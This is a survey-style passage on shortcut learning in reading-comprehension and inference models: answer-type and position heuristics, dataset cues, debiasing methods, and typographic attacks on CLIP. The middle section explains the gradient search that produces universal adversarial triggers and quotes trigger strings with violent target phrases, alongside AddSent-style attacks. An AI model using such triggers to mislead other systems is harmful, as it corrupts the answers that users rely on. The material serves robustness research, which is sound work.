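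The researchers checked some of FastQA's answers by hand to see whether it had learned the heuristic. The heuristic covered 44 of 50 correct answers and accounted for 35 of 55 errors. The errors are better evidence because a careful reader would often give the same correct answers as the heuristic. One question asks for the date of Fresno's record low temperature. The passage first gives the date of the record high, close to the word "Fresno", and FastQA apparently chose that date.

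Zhong and colleagues tested the two parts of the heuristic separately on another recurrent model. When they cut each SQuAD question down to its question word, F1 fell from 80.6 to 23.6, still well above the 4 or so from random guessing. They also left the question unchanged and inserted its nouns into a passage sentence that didn't contain the answer. This lowered F1 from 79.8 to 62.3, while inserting verbs or adjectives lowered it by only seven to nine points. The nouns added no new facts, so they probably just drew the model towards the wrong part of the passage.

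Good readers also expect a person after "who", so the heuristic fails only when another span of the same type has question words around it. AddSent creates this situation by adding a sentence to the passage. GPT-3.5 lost 22 points when Chen and colleagues inserted such sentences, which is indirect evidence that the heuristic, or something like it, persisted in models that came after recurrent ones. Ho and colleagues list older, direct tests in which BERT could answer questions without most of their words, but there seems to be no equivalent test of a 2026 model.

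### When every answer is in the first sentence

BiDAF, BERT and similar extractive models answer by predicting where the span starts and ends. If the answers in the training data tend to be in one part of the passage, such a model can learn to predict spans there. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) measured this effect by training models only on the 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions with answers in the first sentence, then training the same models on a random sample of equal size for comparison. The table gives F1 on the ordinary development set. XLNet is an encoder like BERT that represents positions by the distance between words.

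| Model | Random sample | First-sentence training | Of which: answer in first sentence | Of which: answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.5 | 27.9 | 72.9 | 4.3 |
| BERT | 85.1 | 37.5 | 85.8 | 12.1 |
| XLNet | 88.3 | 45.3 | 87.2 | 16.8 |

When the answer was in the first sentence, the models did about as well as expected from normal training. When it was elsewhere, they nearly always failed. The amount of training data can't explain this, since BERT lost only about four points when it trained on the random sample instead of the full set.

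An experiment by Ko and colleagues showed that the models had learned to ignore later sentences, not simply to prefer low position numbers, though the paper perhaps doesn't quite say so. When every training passage was cut down to its first sentence, BERT's F1 on normal passages rose from 37.5 to 81.2, even though all the answers were still near the start. The model had seen no later text in training that it could learn to ignore. Shuffling the sentences of the full passages worked about as well (81.9).

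Training on other answer positions had a similar effect. BERT scored 43.1 after training on answers in the second sentence and 58.0 after training on answers in the fourth, even though the training sets for later sentences were smaller. The researchers suggest that the bias weakens because the fourth sentence starts at a different point in each passage, which makes position a vaguer cue. On NewsQA, a dataset of questions about CNN stories, BERT had an F1 of 28.0 after first-sentence training and 56.2 after training on an equally large set with answers in later sentences.

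All of this depends on an artificial training set, though. About a third of SQuAD's answers are in the first sentence, but BERT trained on the full dataset scored 88.7 on those and 88.6 on the rest, so ordinary training did not give it a visible preference for the first sentence. Zhong and colleagues found that shuffling the sentences in test passages lowered their model's F1 by six points, but some of that loss may come from pronouns that no longer follow the names they refer to.

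Ko and colleagues expected models that write out an answer to suffer less than models that choose positions, but they left this for future work. Today's large language models write out their answers and don't need to be fine-tuned on SQuAD first. In very long prompts, they show a different position effect, tending to use facts from the middle less reliably than facts near either end. The method tested on the Qwen models in the third section was meant to reduce this "lost in the middle" problem. Because the problem arises without any deliberately skewed training set, it isn't evidence for or against the bias that Ko and colleagues created. There appears to be no 2026 test of that bias.

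### One phrase for every question

The words around an answer can also act as a cue. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short phrases that would make a model give the same wrong answer to any question of a given type. An attacker can add the same trigger to every passage, whereas AddAny, the word search from the second section, has to be run again for each question.

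For SQuAD, the researchers chose a target answer, such as "donald trump" for "who" questions, then searched for words to put around it, using 2,000 questions held out from the training data. The search uses the model's loss, L, which falls as the model becomes more likely to give the target answer, and each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model.

The search starts with filler, such as "the" repeated, and replaces one word at a time. Let eᵢ be the embedding of the current word in position i, and ∇L the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in eᵢ changes, averaged over a batch of questions. The loss after swapping in a word with embedding e′ is then roughly

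L(e′) ≈ L(eᵢ) + (e′ − eᵢ) · ∇L

This is a first-order approximation, meaning that it treats the loss as a straight line around the current word. The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so the search looks for the word in the vocabulary V that makes the second term as small as possible:

minimise (e′ − eᵢ) · ∇L over all e′ in V

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the current word is at (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient is (−3, 1). A candidate at (0.9, 0.0) differs from the current word by (0.7, −0.1), so its term is 0.7 × (−3) + (−0.1) × 1 = −2.2. A candidate at (0.1, 0.8) gets (−0.1) × (−3) + 0.7 × 1 = 1.0. The formula predicts that the first will lower the loss and the second will raise it.

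One gradient calculation can rank the whole vocabulary, whereas trying each word would mean running the model thousands of times. But the ranking relies on a linear approximation of the loss, which may be inaccurate because word embeddings can be far apart. Wallace and colleagues therefore calculated the actual loss for the 20 best candidates at each position. They kept the five best sequences as they moved from left to right, and repeated the process over new batches.

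The resulting strings look like nonsense with a few familiar words. The one for "why" questions is "why how ; known because : to kill american people". The researchers made these triggers for BiDAF and then tested them on QANet. The table gives the percentage of development questions for which a model returned exactly the target answer.

| Question | Target answer | BiDAF, target only | BiDAF, full trigger | QANet, target only | QANet, full trigger |
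|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| why | to kill american people | 0.6 | 31.6 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| who | donald trump | 13.8 | 48.3 | 14.5 | 21.9 |
| when | january 2014 | 28.6 | 44.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 |
| where | new york | 16.9 | 46.7 | 5.4 | 9.4 |

On BiDAF, the surrounding words made a large difference. They also worked with other target answers, and when the researchers replaced the violent phrase in the "why" trigger with "bomb in the classroom", the success rate rose from 31.6% to 44.5%. On QANet, most of the "when" trigger's effect came from the date itself. A bare date in front of the passage misled the model on 19.2% of "when" questions, and the rest of the trigger added less than two points.

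The higher figure in the paper's abstract, 72% of "why" questions, comes from a shortened trigger used on a version of BiDAF with ELMo, a newer kind of word representation. Wallace and colleagues removed words from the trigger, checked the effect on that same model and kept the most damaging version. The original trigger had worked on 49.7% of the questions.

### What the triggers exploit

Wallace and colleagues then asked whether the triggers simply repeat words that tend to appear beside answers in SQuAD. They collected the four words on either side of each correct answer and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and the type of question:

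PMI(word, type) = log [p(word, type) / (p(word) × p(type))]

PMI is high when a word appears beside answers to one type of question more often than chance would predict. In SQuAD, "because" has the highest PMI of any word just before the answers to "why" questions, and the "why" trigger contains it. But the "who" trigger contains "how", which never appears in the four words before an answer to a "who" question. When the researchers built triggers from high-PMI words alone, even the best of 20 attempts did little better than the target answer alone on most question types. On "when" questions, the best attempt misled BiDAF 29.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for the date alone. Word order also matters. Shuffling the words around the target cut the average success rate for "why" questions from 31.6% to 1.7%, though the drop was much smaller for other question types.

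Answer type explains more of the triggers' success. When BiDAF was given only the question word, the triggers made it choose the planted answer for every "who", "when" and "where" question and for 96% of "why" questions. With whole questions, the triggers failed more than half the time, so the rest of the question must often have helped the model avoid the planted answer.

Moving the triggers from the start of the passage to the end lowered their success rate on "who" questions from 34.4% to 13.5%, but raised it on "why" questions from 31.6% to 37.4%. The search had optimised the triggers for the start, so these figures don't show whether BiDAF favoured the start in general.

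The link to dataset cues is much clearer in natural language inference. Putting the word "nobody" in front of SNLI hypotheses made one model label 99.4% of entailed pairs as contradictions. As the previous section described, "nobody" occurs almost only in SNLI's contradictions and has the highest PMI with that label. A person might also read "nobody" as a real negation, but "championship" negates nothing, and it still cut the same model's accuracy on entailed pairs from 89.5% to 0.06%, mostly because the model labeled them neutral.

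Getting the models to label contradictions as entailments was far harder, and none of the five best trigger words lowered accuracy on contradictions by more than about 25 points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models' main cue for entailment is word overlap, and one fixed word can't overlap with thousands of different premises. The HANS results also suggest that models rely on word overlap to predict entailment.

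Later work has mostly tried to make triggers sound natural. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports some success, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) has the same aim. The 2026 paper suggests that its method would extend to question answering, but it tests only sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. The SQuAD result therefore still has no update for current models. Reusing the old triggers would be a weak test of these models, because the search fitted those triggers to BiDAF.

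### A grammatical template for each subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. If questions about geography often share one template, a model may learn to respond to the template itself by naming a country. The researchers report that a model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template.

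To control the cue, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements made from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own deliberately vague template. For example, "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France" expressed the relation between a place and its country. The model had to supply the final name, in this example "France".

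They then changed the wording as shown below, and also tried templates from other subject areas with the same pairs of names. The figures are percentages of correct completions for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and the largest (13 billion).

| Wording | Example | 1B, own template | 1B, other subject's | 13B, own template | 13B, other subject's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 93 | 42 | 94 | 40 |
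| Synonyms | is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 91 | 40 | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 90 | 41 | 93 | 56 |
| Random words | operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 24 | 25 | 13 | 24 |

Using a template from another subject area cut accuracy by about half, even with wording the model had seen in training, and the larger model was no more robust. When the template came from the right subject area, reversing the meaning made almost no difference. This is another case of overstability, although the antonym example is a poor reversal because two things that "lack a detachment" are presumably attached.

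When the words were random, the models mostly failed to answer correctly, and they did no better with the right template than with a wrong one. This row of results complicates the Paris example because it suggests that the sequence of parts of speech isn't enough on its own. A model can evidently answer a nonsense question occasionally, but the average accuracy is low. The synonym and antonym versions keep small words such as "is" and "a" that the random version loses, so the models may have relied on a mixture of grammar and these words.

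Results from a fifth kind of wording, a paraphrase with a different structure, suggest that the template plays some role. Accuracy fell from 93% to 53% for the small model, but only from 94% to 84% for the large one. Larger size seems to help when the structure changes but the meaning stays clear.

Some of the errors with other subjects' templates are also debatable. Given "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", one model wrote "province" where the answer key had "Spain". In training, that template had appeared with statements about what kind of thing something is, and the vague wording didn't indicate that the answer should be a country. The experiment shows that models readily learn such a link when it is perfectly reliable in their training data, but not how often they learn one from ordinary text.

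### Templates in models already in use

Shaib and colleagues used Flan, a collection of tasks with fixed prompt wordings that developers use to train models to follow instructions. One task is to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. OLMo-2-7B, which had trained on this task, labelled 85% of tweets correctly when the prompts used synonyms of wordings classed as belonging to the task's own subject, but only 48% when they used synonyms of other wordings. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 36%, while Llama-4-Maverick's was 33% in both cases.

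These gaps are harder to interpret because the researchers didn't know which wordings each model had seen with which tweets. They counted a wording as belonging to the subject if the model had answered correctly with it, and as foreign if it had not. If a model gets a tweet right with three wordings and wrong with two only because those two are confusing, close synonyms of the three will probably work better than close synonyms of the two. This would produce a gap that has nothing to do with grammar or subject. The samples also look tiny, since Llama's four scores with its "own" wordings (33%, 67%, 83% and 50%) are all multiples of one sixth.

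When asked how the attitude of a tweet about a film night would *not* be labelled, GPT-4o-mini replied that it would likely be labelled as positive. It answered the more usual question of how the tweet would be labelled, but a familiar task or familiar words could have caused this error as easily as a familiar sentence template.

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they can't confirm that either model was trained on Flan. They tested no reasoning models. There also seems to be no published measurement for a 2026 model. A convincing measurement would have to assign wordings to subject areas before looking at the model's answers.

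## Why training produces shortcuts and what removes them

Shaib and colleagues designed their templates to be perfectly reliable cues. In ordinary datasets, cues arise by accident, mostly while people are writing the examples. Training then often turns a cue into a shortcut, because relying on the cue is easier to learn than the intended skill.

### How writing habits tie words to labels

As the first section described, crowdworkers who need a contradiction often just negate the premise. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, describe such habits with a simple model. Imagine a worker drawing examples from an ideal pool in which a word appears equally often with each of two labels. Whenever the word comes up with the less natural label, the worker throws the example away with probability r and draws again. Among the examples with that word, the share with the favoured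 label is then

p(label | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

Suppose the worker draws 100 examples with the word, 50 for each label, and r is 0.5. All 50 with the favoured label are kept, along with about 25 of the others, so the favoured label's share is about 50/75, or two-thirds. Gardner and colleagues claim only that this process produces data similar to what people write, not that people write this way.

Collecting more examples from the same workers doesn't help, because the share stays at two-thirds. Hiring more workers helps when their habits differ, since one person's preference can cancel another's. It doesn't remove habits they have in common, such as those caused by the task's instructions, which may be how "outdoors" became a cue in SNLI. Gardner and colleagues suggest prompting writers with images instead of text, or giving them random words to include.

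### A test for single words

The same paper gives a test for whether a word is tied to a label:

z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p is the share we would expect if the word were unrelated to the label. Suppose a word occurs in 100 hypotheses, 60 of them contradictions, in a dataset with three equally common labels. Then p is 1/3 and z = (0.60 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 100) = 0.267 / 0.047, or about 5.7.

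A z of 2 would be notable for a single word, but testing a whole vocabulary produces many such values by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI and divided their significance level of 0.01 by that number, which raises the threshold to a z of about 5. The word in the example exceeds this threshold, but if it had occurred only ten times, with six contradictions, its z would be 1.8.

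Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Wallace and colleagues used to study their triggers, depends only on how a word's occurrences are split among the labels. Researchers who rank words by PMI therefore need an arbitrary cutoff to exclude rare ones. The z-test also accounts for frequency, so it can detect very common words that lean only slightly toward one label. A word that occurs 10,000 times is flagged if about 36% of its occurrences have the same label, instead of the expected 33%. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", perhaps because workers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose or a destination.

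A word can have a high z without a model using it. To test whether models use such words, Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to an ALBERT model fine-tuned on SNLI. They compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The difference was only 2.2 points for a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, an entailment dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI. One-word inputs are unnatural, though, so the models may treat these words differently in a full sentence.

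### Whether every such correlation is a fault

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language-understanding task, no single word should give any information about the label. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also be negated or used sarcastically. Someone who just wants to sort reviews can sensibly use the correlation, but Gardner and colleagues think a test of understanding has to remove it.

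Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats two very different correlations alike. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will be more common in positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the review positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" doesn't. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but they are much less likely to use "amazing" as an insult. The correlation with "pizza" is therefore more likely to fail on new data.

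Eisenstein also shows how unrealistic the strict standard is. In his example, reviewers write only "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" when they are pleased, and "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" when they are not. The verb and the adjective each carry no information about the label on their own only if all four phrases are equally common, and few people write like this. Even in such a dataset, replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" would reverse the label, so a word can matter without being correlated with the label. He concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task as well as statistics.

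Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn the distinction into two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" in "The differential will not grow" is necessary but not sufficient. The sentence contradicts its premise, that the differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time", because of "not", but many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. Joshi and colleagues also classify word overlap as necessary but not sufficient.

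On this account, a model reads properly when it uses "not", but takes a shortcut if it answers "contradiction" whenever the word appears. Researchers can deal with an irrelevant feature, such as the director's name, by balancing the training data or erasing the feature from the model's internal representation. But for necessary features such as "not", Joshi and colleagues found that balancing didn't make models equally accurate with and without the feature, and that erasing it significantly lowered performance.

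Necessary features also make robustness harder to measure. To test whether overlap alone makes a model answer "entailment", researchers have to keep the overlap and change something else, and the model may fail because of that other change. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI correctly labelled 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS, the word-overlap test from the third section, but 93.6% of the non-entailed pairs with high overlap in MNLI. BERT's scores were 12.9% and 82.5%.

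Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives, so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the gap. But the MNLI pairs may be too easy, because models can probably solve many of them with the negation shortcut described in the third section. The real extent of the problem is probably somewhere between what the two scores suggest.

### Why models learn the shortcut first

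When a cue and the intended skill both fit the training examples, a model could learn either. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) investigated why models so often learn the shortcut. They made two sets of paired questions from SQuAD. In each pair, the easy version can be answered with a shortcut, while the hard version requires the model to recognise a paraphrase.

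In the first set, the shortcut is answer type. One question asks who "was named the most influential music girl", a machine paraphrase of the passage's statement that Forbes rated Beyoncé "the most powerful female musician". In the hard version, the next sentence mentions someone called Lisa, so a model has to match the two descriptions. The easy version leaves out that sentence, so Beyoncé is the only person to choose. In the other set, the shortcut is word overlap. Its hard passages express the answer only in different words from the question, while its easy passages also include a sentence that repeats the question's wording.

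BERT learned the easy versions of the questions in fewer training steps and with fewer units. On the answer-type set, it reached an F1 of 90% on its training questions after 250 steps with easy versions and 350 with hard ones. When the researchers blocked some of the units in BERT's last layer to imitate a smaller model, it needed 96 working units to reach 91% on the easy questions and 384 on the hard ones.

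When Lai and colleagues trained models on mixtures of the easy and hard versions, scores on easy questions rose first in every mixture. With 10% easy questions in the answer-type set, the gap between BiDAF's scores on easy and hard questions peaked at 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as the model improved on the hard ones. With 90% easy questions, its score on hard questions barely changed after the early stage of training. BiDAF's F1 on hard test questions was 69% when all its training questions were hard and 55% when 90% were easy.

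One question asks when Luther graduated. The passage says that he entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. After training on hard questions only, BiDAF tended to connect "graduate" with the degree and answer 1506. When more than 70% of the training questions were easy, it linked "when" to a date but no longer connected "graduate" with the degree.

Lai and colleagues argue that training changes a model in whatever direction reduces its errors fastest. In their account, a shortcut quickly removes most errors, and the few that remain are too weak a signal to teach the harder skill. The results fit this explanation but have another possible cause. Raising the share of easy questions to 90% also cut the number of hard ones from about 6,300 to 630, so BiDAF had much less practice with paraphrases. Training it on those 630 alone would show how much of the 14-point drop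 comes from the shortcut.

### Retraining on the attack

If a dataset has too few examples that go against a shortcut, the obvious remedy is to add some. Jia and Liang tried this with AddSent, their attack that adds a misleading sentence to the passage. They ran its automatic steps on SQuAD's training examples but left out the crowdworkers' corrections because these would have cost too much. They then trained BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered examples together. The table gives F1 scores.

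| Test passages | Ordinary training | With AddSent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining nearly cancelled the effect of AddSent and barely lowered performance on ordinary questions. AddSentMod is the same attack, except that it uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean", and puts the misleading sentence at the start of the passage. Retraining improved the score against this version by only five points.

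Jia and Liang conclude that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Because AddSentMod changes both the position of the added sentence and the fake answers, we can't tell which mattered more. Either way, the model learned cues in the added examples, as BERT probably did when it trained on HANS-like pairs.

More varied attacks make better training data. Ho and colleagues report significant gains in robustness from AddSentDiverse, which puts the misleading sentence in different places. They also cite work in which a few adversarial examples greatly improved scores, and take this as a sign of how useful such data can be. But Jia and Liang's result suggests that scores may improve because a few examples are enough for a model to learn the attack's quirks. Researchers can only determine which explanation is right by testing the model with a different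 attack. Someone also has to find the shortcut before a model can be retrained this way.

### Questions without an answer

SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 extension of SQuAD, adds questions that the passage doesn't answer. Crowdworkers wrote them to look like answerable ones, so a model that always picks the most similar sentence will get them wrong. Training on these questions might therefore weaken the overlap shortcut. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning three encoders on each version of SQuAD, then adding AddSent-style sentences to the passages of answerable questions. The last column shows the results when the models couldn't reply that a question had no answer.

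| F1 under attack | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

The SQuAD 2.0 models look less robust than the ordinary SQuAD models when they are allowed to give no answer, because the attack made them switch from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 15–21% of the questions. They apparently rejected the added sentence but didn't return to the one that fit. When they had to answer, they beat the ordinary SQuAD models by five to seven points, and this advantage carried over to four of five other question-answering datasets. But forcing an answer only makes sense if the question is known to have one, and users of a real system often don't know whether it does.

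Tran and colleagues suspected that the new questions had taught the models a different shortcut, which is to find the sentence most like the question and decide from it alone whether an answer exists. They tested this with an attack that adds a sentence to the passage, copying the question's wording but inserting "not". For a question about which choice is typically "left independent", they added that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". A careful reader would dismiss that sentence and find the answer, "encoding", elsewhere in the passage.

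The attack cut the three models' F1 scores by 57 to 61 points, to between 21 and 29. The models switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 38–45% of the questions, which supports the suspicion. On another 18–23%, they switched to a wrong answer. The researchers report this attack only for the SQuAD 2.0 models, so it isn't clear whether models trained on the original SQuAD would have lost fewer points overall.

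### Training beside a model that knows only the cue

Another approach keeps the dataset and changes how the model learns from it. Researchers first train a bias-only model, which sees nothing but the cue. For NLI, this could be a model that reads only the hypothesis. They then train the main model while combining its predictions with those of the bias-only model. One way to combine them, which Clark and colleagues applied to SQuAD in 2019, is a product of experts:

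p(y | x) = p_main(y | x) × p_bias(y | x) / Σ p_main(y′ | x) × p_bias(y′ | x)

Here x is the input, y is a label, and the sum runs over all labels y′. Training adjusts the main model so that the combined prediction is right. After training, researchers discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

Suppose "never" occurs in 100 training hypotheses, of which 80 are labelled contradiction, 10 entailment and 10 neutral. An untrained main model gives each label a probability of 1/3. In standard training, each contradiction example pushes the model's contradiction score up by 1 minus the current probability of contradiction, and each other example pushes it down by that probability. The net push is 80 × 0.67 − 20 × 0.33, or about 47 upwards, so the model learns to associate "never" with contradiction.

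If we now add a bias-only model that gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 whenever "never" appears, the combined probability is also 0.8. The pushes are then 80 × 0.2 = 16 upwards and 20 × 0.8 = 16 downwards, so they cancel out. The main model no longer gains anything from learning the cue, and can reduce its errors only by finding other differences between the 80 contradictions and the 20 exceptions.

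Clark and colleagues' second method, learned-mixin, uses a learned parameter to control the balance between the bias-only model and the main model. Ho and colleagues also describe methods that use the bias-only model's predictions to give less weight to examples that the cue already explains, or to make the main model less certain about them. According to their survey, most reading-comprehension work on removing shortcuts tests on AddSent-style passages, and few other public test sets exist. There is therefore little evidence on how well these methods work against other attacks.

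Researchers have to know the cue to build a bias-only model. When they don't, they can instead use a weak model, with too few parameters or too little training, on the assumption that it learns mostly shortcuts. Lai and colleagues' results support this assumption, since BERT learned the easy questions in fewer steps and with fewer units. But a weak model will also learn any genuine skill that is easy, and the method could then make the main model less likely to learn that skill.

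### Examples written to fool a model

Adversarial data collection can counter a shortcut that no one has identified. People write examples for a trained model to answer, and the dataset keeps the ones it gets wrong. Adversarial NLI (ANLI) collected hypotheses this way, and Bartolo and colleagues did the same for reading-comprehension questions in 2020. If the model relies on a shortcut, writers will soon find that examples where the shortcut fails tend to fool the model, even if they can't say what the shortcut is.

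The resulting data are harder but still contain cues. As described earlier, a RoBERTa model that saw only ANLI's hypotheses still did better than guessing. Gardner and colleagues' account of rejected examples suggests one way this could happen, since here only the examples that the trained model gets wrong are kept. Suppose writers produce 60 contradictions and 40 other hypotheses with the word "never", and the model takes "never" as a sign of contradiction. If it fails on 10% of the contradictions and half of the others, 6 contradictions and 20 others remain, so "never" becomes a cue against contradiction.

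Ho and colleagues note that human-written examples of this kind are usually more diverse than generated ones, but they cost more and still reflect their writers' habits. In later work, Bartolo and colleagues used automatic procedures to improve the data and obtained stronger results.

Filtering existing data is cheaper than collecting new data. An earlier method had picked out SNLI examples that were ambiguous for a model, and these had proved to be better training data than the full set. When Gardner and colleagues applied their z-test to these examples, they found far fewer words tied to labels than in a random sample of the same size. But filtering can nearly remove a word from the data. Getting rid of the cue "nobody" in SNLI, for instance, could mean throwing out most of the sentences that contain it.

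### Small edits that change the answer

Researchers can also change a few words in an existing example so that a different label becomes correct. A dataset of ordinary text almost never contains two examples that differ by only a word or two, so a rule that ignores the crucial word can fit the data as well as one that uses it.

How well the edits remove cues depends on how often they change the label. Suppose 60% of the reviews that contain "film" are positive, and editors keep that word but reverse the label with probability s. Among the edited reviews, the positive share is 0.6 × (1 − s) + 0.4 × s. If s is 0.5, the share is 50% and the cue disappears. If editors always reverse the label, the share is 40%, and "film" becomes a cue for negative reviews.

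Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend changing the label about half the time. They derive this from assumptions that they admit human editors can't meet, but the guideline seems useful in practice. In edited questions from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, the label changed 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no words had a detectable link to an answer. Editors of IMDb film reviews changed the label every time, and the edited reviews had about as many words linked to a label as the originals. Combining the original and edited reviews would balance out words like "film", but not words like "great" and "terrible" that editors swap to change the label.

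Training on counterfactual edits has helped less than researchers hoped. Huang, Liu and Bowman reported in 2020 that models trained on SNLI with such edits generalised no better than models trained on unedited data. Gardner and colleagues cite this result and warn that large edited datasets are unlikely to be free of cues, because editors' habits can also introduce them.

The edits have been more useful as tests. Ho and colleagues report that model scores dropped sharply when experts made small edits that changed the correct answers to examples from ten datasets. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises, described earlier, also revealed a weakness in RoBERTa that its overall score did not show.

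### Stating the rule in words

With a language model, researchers can describe the shortcut in plain English and use the description during training. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, first tried this on an artificial task with two possible rules. Each of the 200 training examples gives two numbers and an answer, such as 3 and 7 with the answer 5. The model could add 2 to the first number or subtract 2 from the second. Both rules fit the training examples, but on a test pair such as 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3.

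Their method calculates the model's loss on each example three times. L₀ is the loss on the example alone, L₊ is the loss when a sentence stating the intended rule comes first, and L₋ is the loss when a sentence stating the misleading rule does. Training minimises

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

where λ and γ set the strength of the added terms. The minus sign means that training discourages the model from reaching the right answer by the wrong rule. At test time, the model sees neither sentence. When the intended rule used the first number, Llama 3.1 8B followed it on 65.3% of test items after ordinary fine-tuning and on 96.3% after the new method.

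Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models on a small part of MNLI and tested them on HANS. "Rule in prompt" means ordinary training with the intended rule placed before each example. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rule in prompt | 91.7 | 98.9 | 42.3 |
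| Llama 3.1 8B | New method | 91.5 | 98.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rule in prompt | 92.8 | 99.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | New method | 92.9 | 99.0 | 50.3 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, both models labeled nearly all entailed pairs as entailment, but they also gave that label to most non-entailed pairs, much as BERT had in 2019. The new method raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs by five to eight points, but the models still got only about half of them right. These are small models from 2024, and fine-tuning on MNLI may have introduced the shortcut, so the results don't show how larger models perform without that fine-tuning.

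A test on medical diagnosis had a similar result. The models read case descriptions, some of which included an early suggestion of a diagnosis. When a suggestion appeared, it was correct in 70% of training cases but wrong in every test case. Llama's accuracy with a wrong suggestion rose from 37.0% after ordinary training to 45.2% with the new method, still 23 points below its accuracy without a suggestion. Putting the intended rule in the training prompts gave 43.7%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the new loss. A single instruction to follow the intended rule and avoid the shortcut lowered accuracy to 20.7%.

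The wording of the rules also affects how much they help. Models that detect toxic comments may treat words for a group of people as a sign of toxicity. On this task, five versions of the rules all beat ordinary training, with gains ranging from 6 to 10 points of average F1. In every experiment, a person had to know the misleading rule and write it down before training began. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger language model could propose and refine the rules, but they haven't tested whether it would find the right ones.

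## Image classifiers that follow written labels

Text in pictures, such as words on road signs, packaging and sticky notes, can also mislead image classifiers. Some report the written word instead of what the picture shows. Researchers call writing that causes this error a typographic attack. If a classifier labels a clock as a taxi because a note beside it reads "taxi", the picture is an adversarial example, because a person would still call the object a clock. Unlike an overstable reading model, the classifier changes an answer it should have kept.

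### How CLIP scores a picture

Much of the evidence concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and its text encoder does the same for text. OpenAI trained the two networks together on 400 million captioned pictures, so that a picture's vector would be close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, describes the training data as unfiltered and very noisy.

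To classify a picture, a user supplies a list of labels, usually in a phrase such as "a photo of a clock". The text encoder turns each label k into a vector tₖ, and the image encoder turns the picture into a vector v. CLIP then compares the picture with each label by cosine similarity:

cos(v, tₖ) = (v · tₖ) / (|v| × |tₖ|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A softmax turns these similarities into probabilities that add up to 1:

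p(k) = exp(s × cos(v, tₖ)) / Σ exp(s × cos(v, tⱼ))

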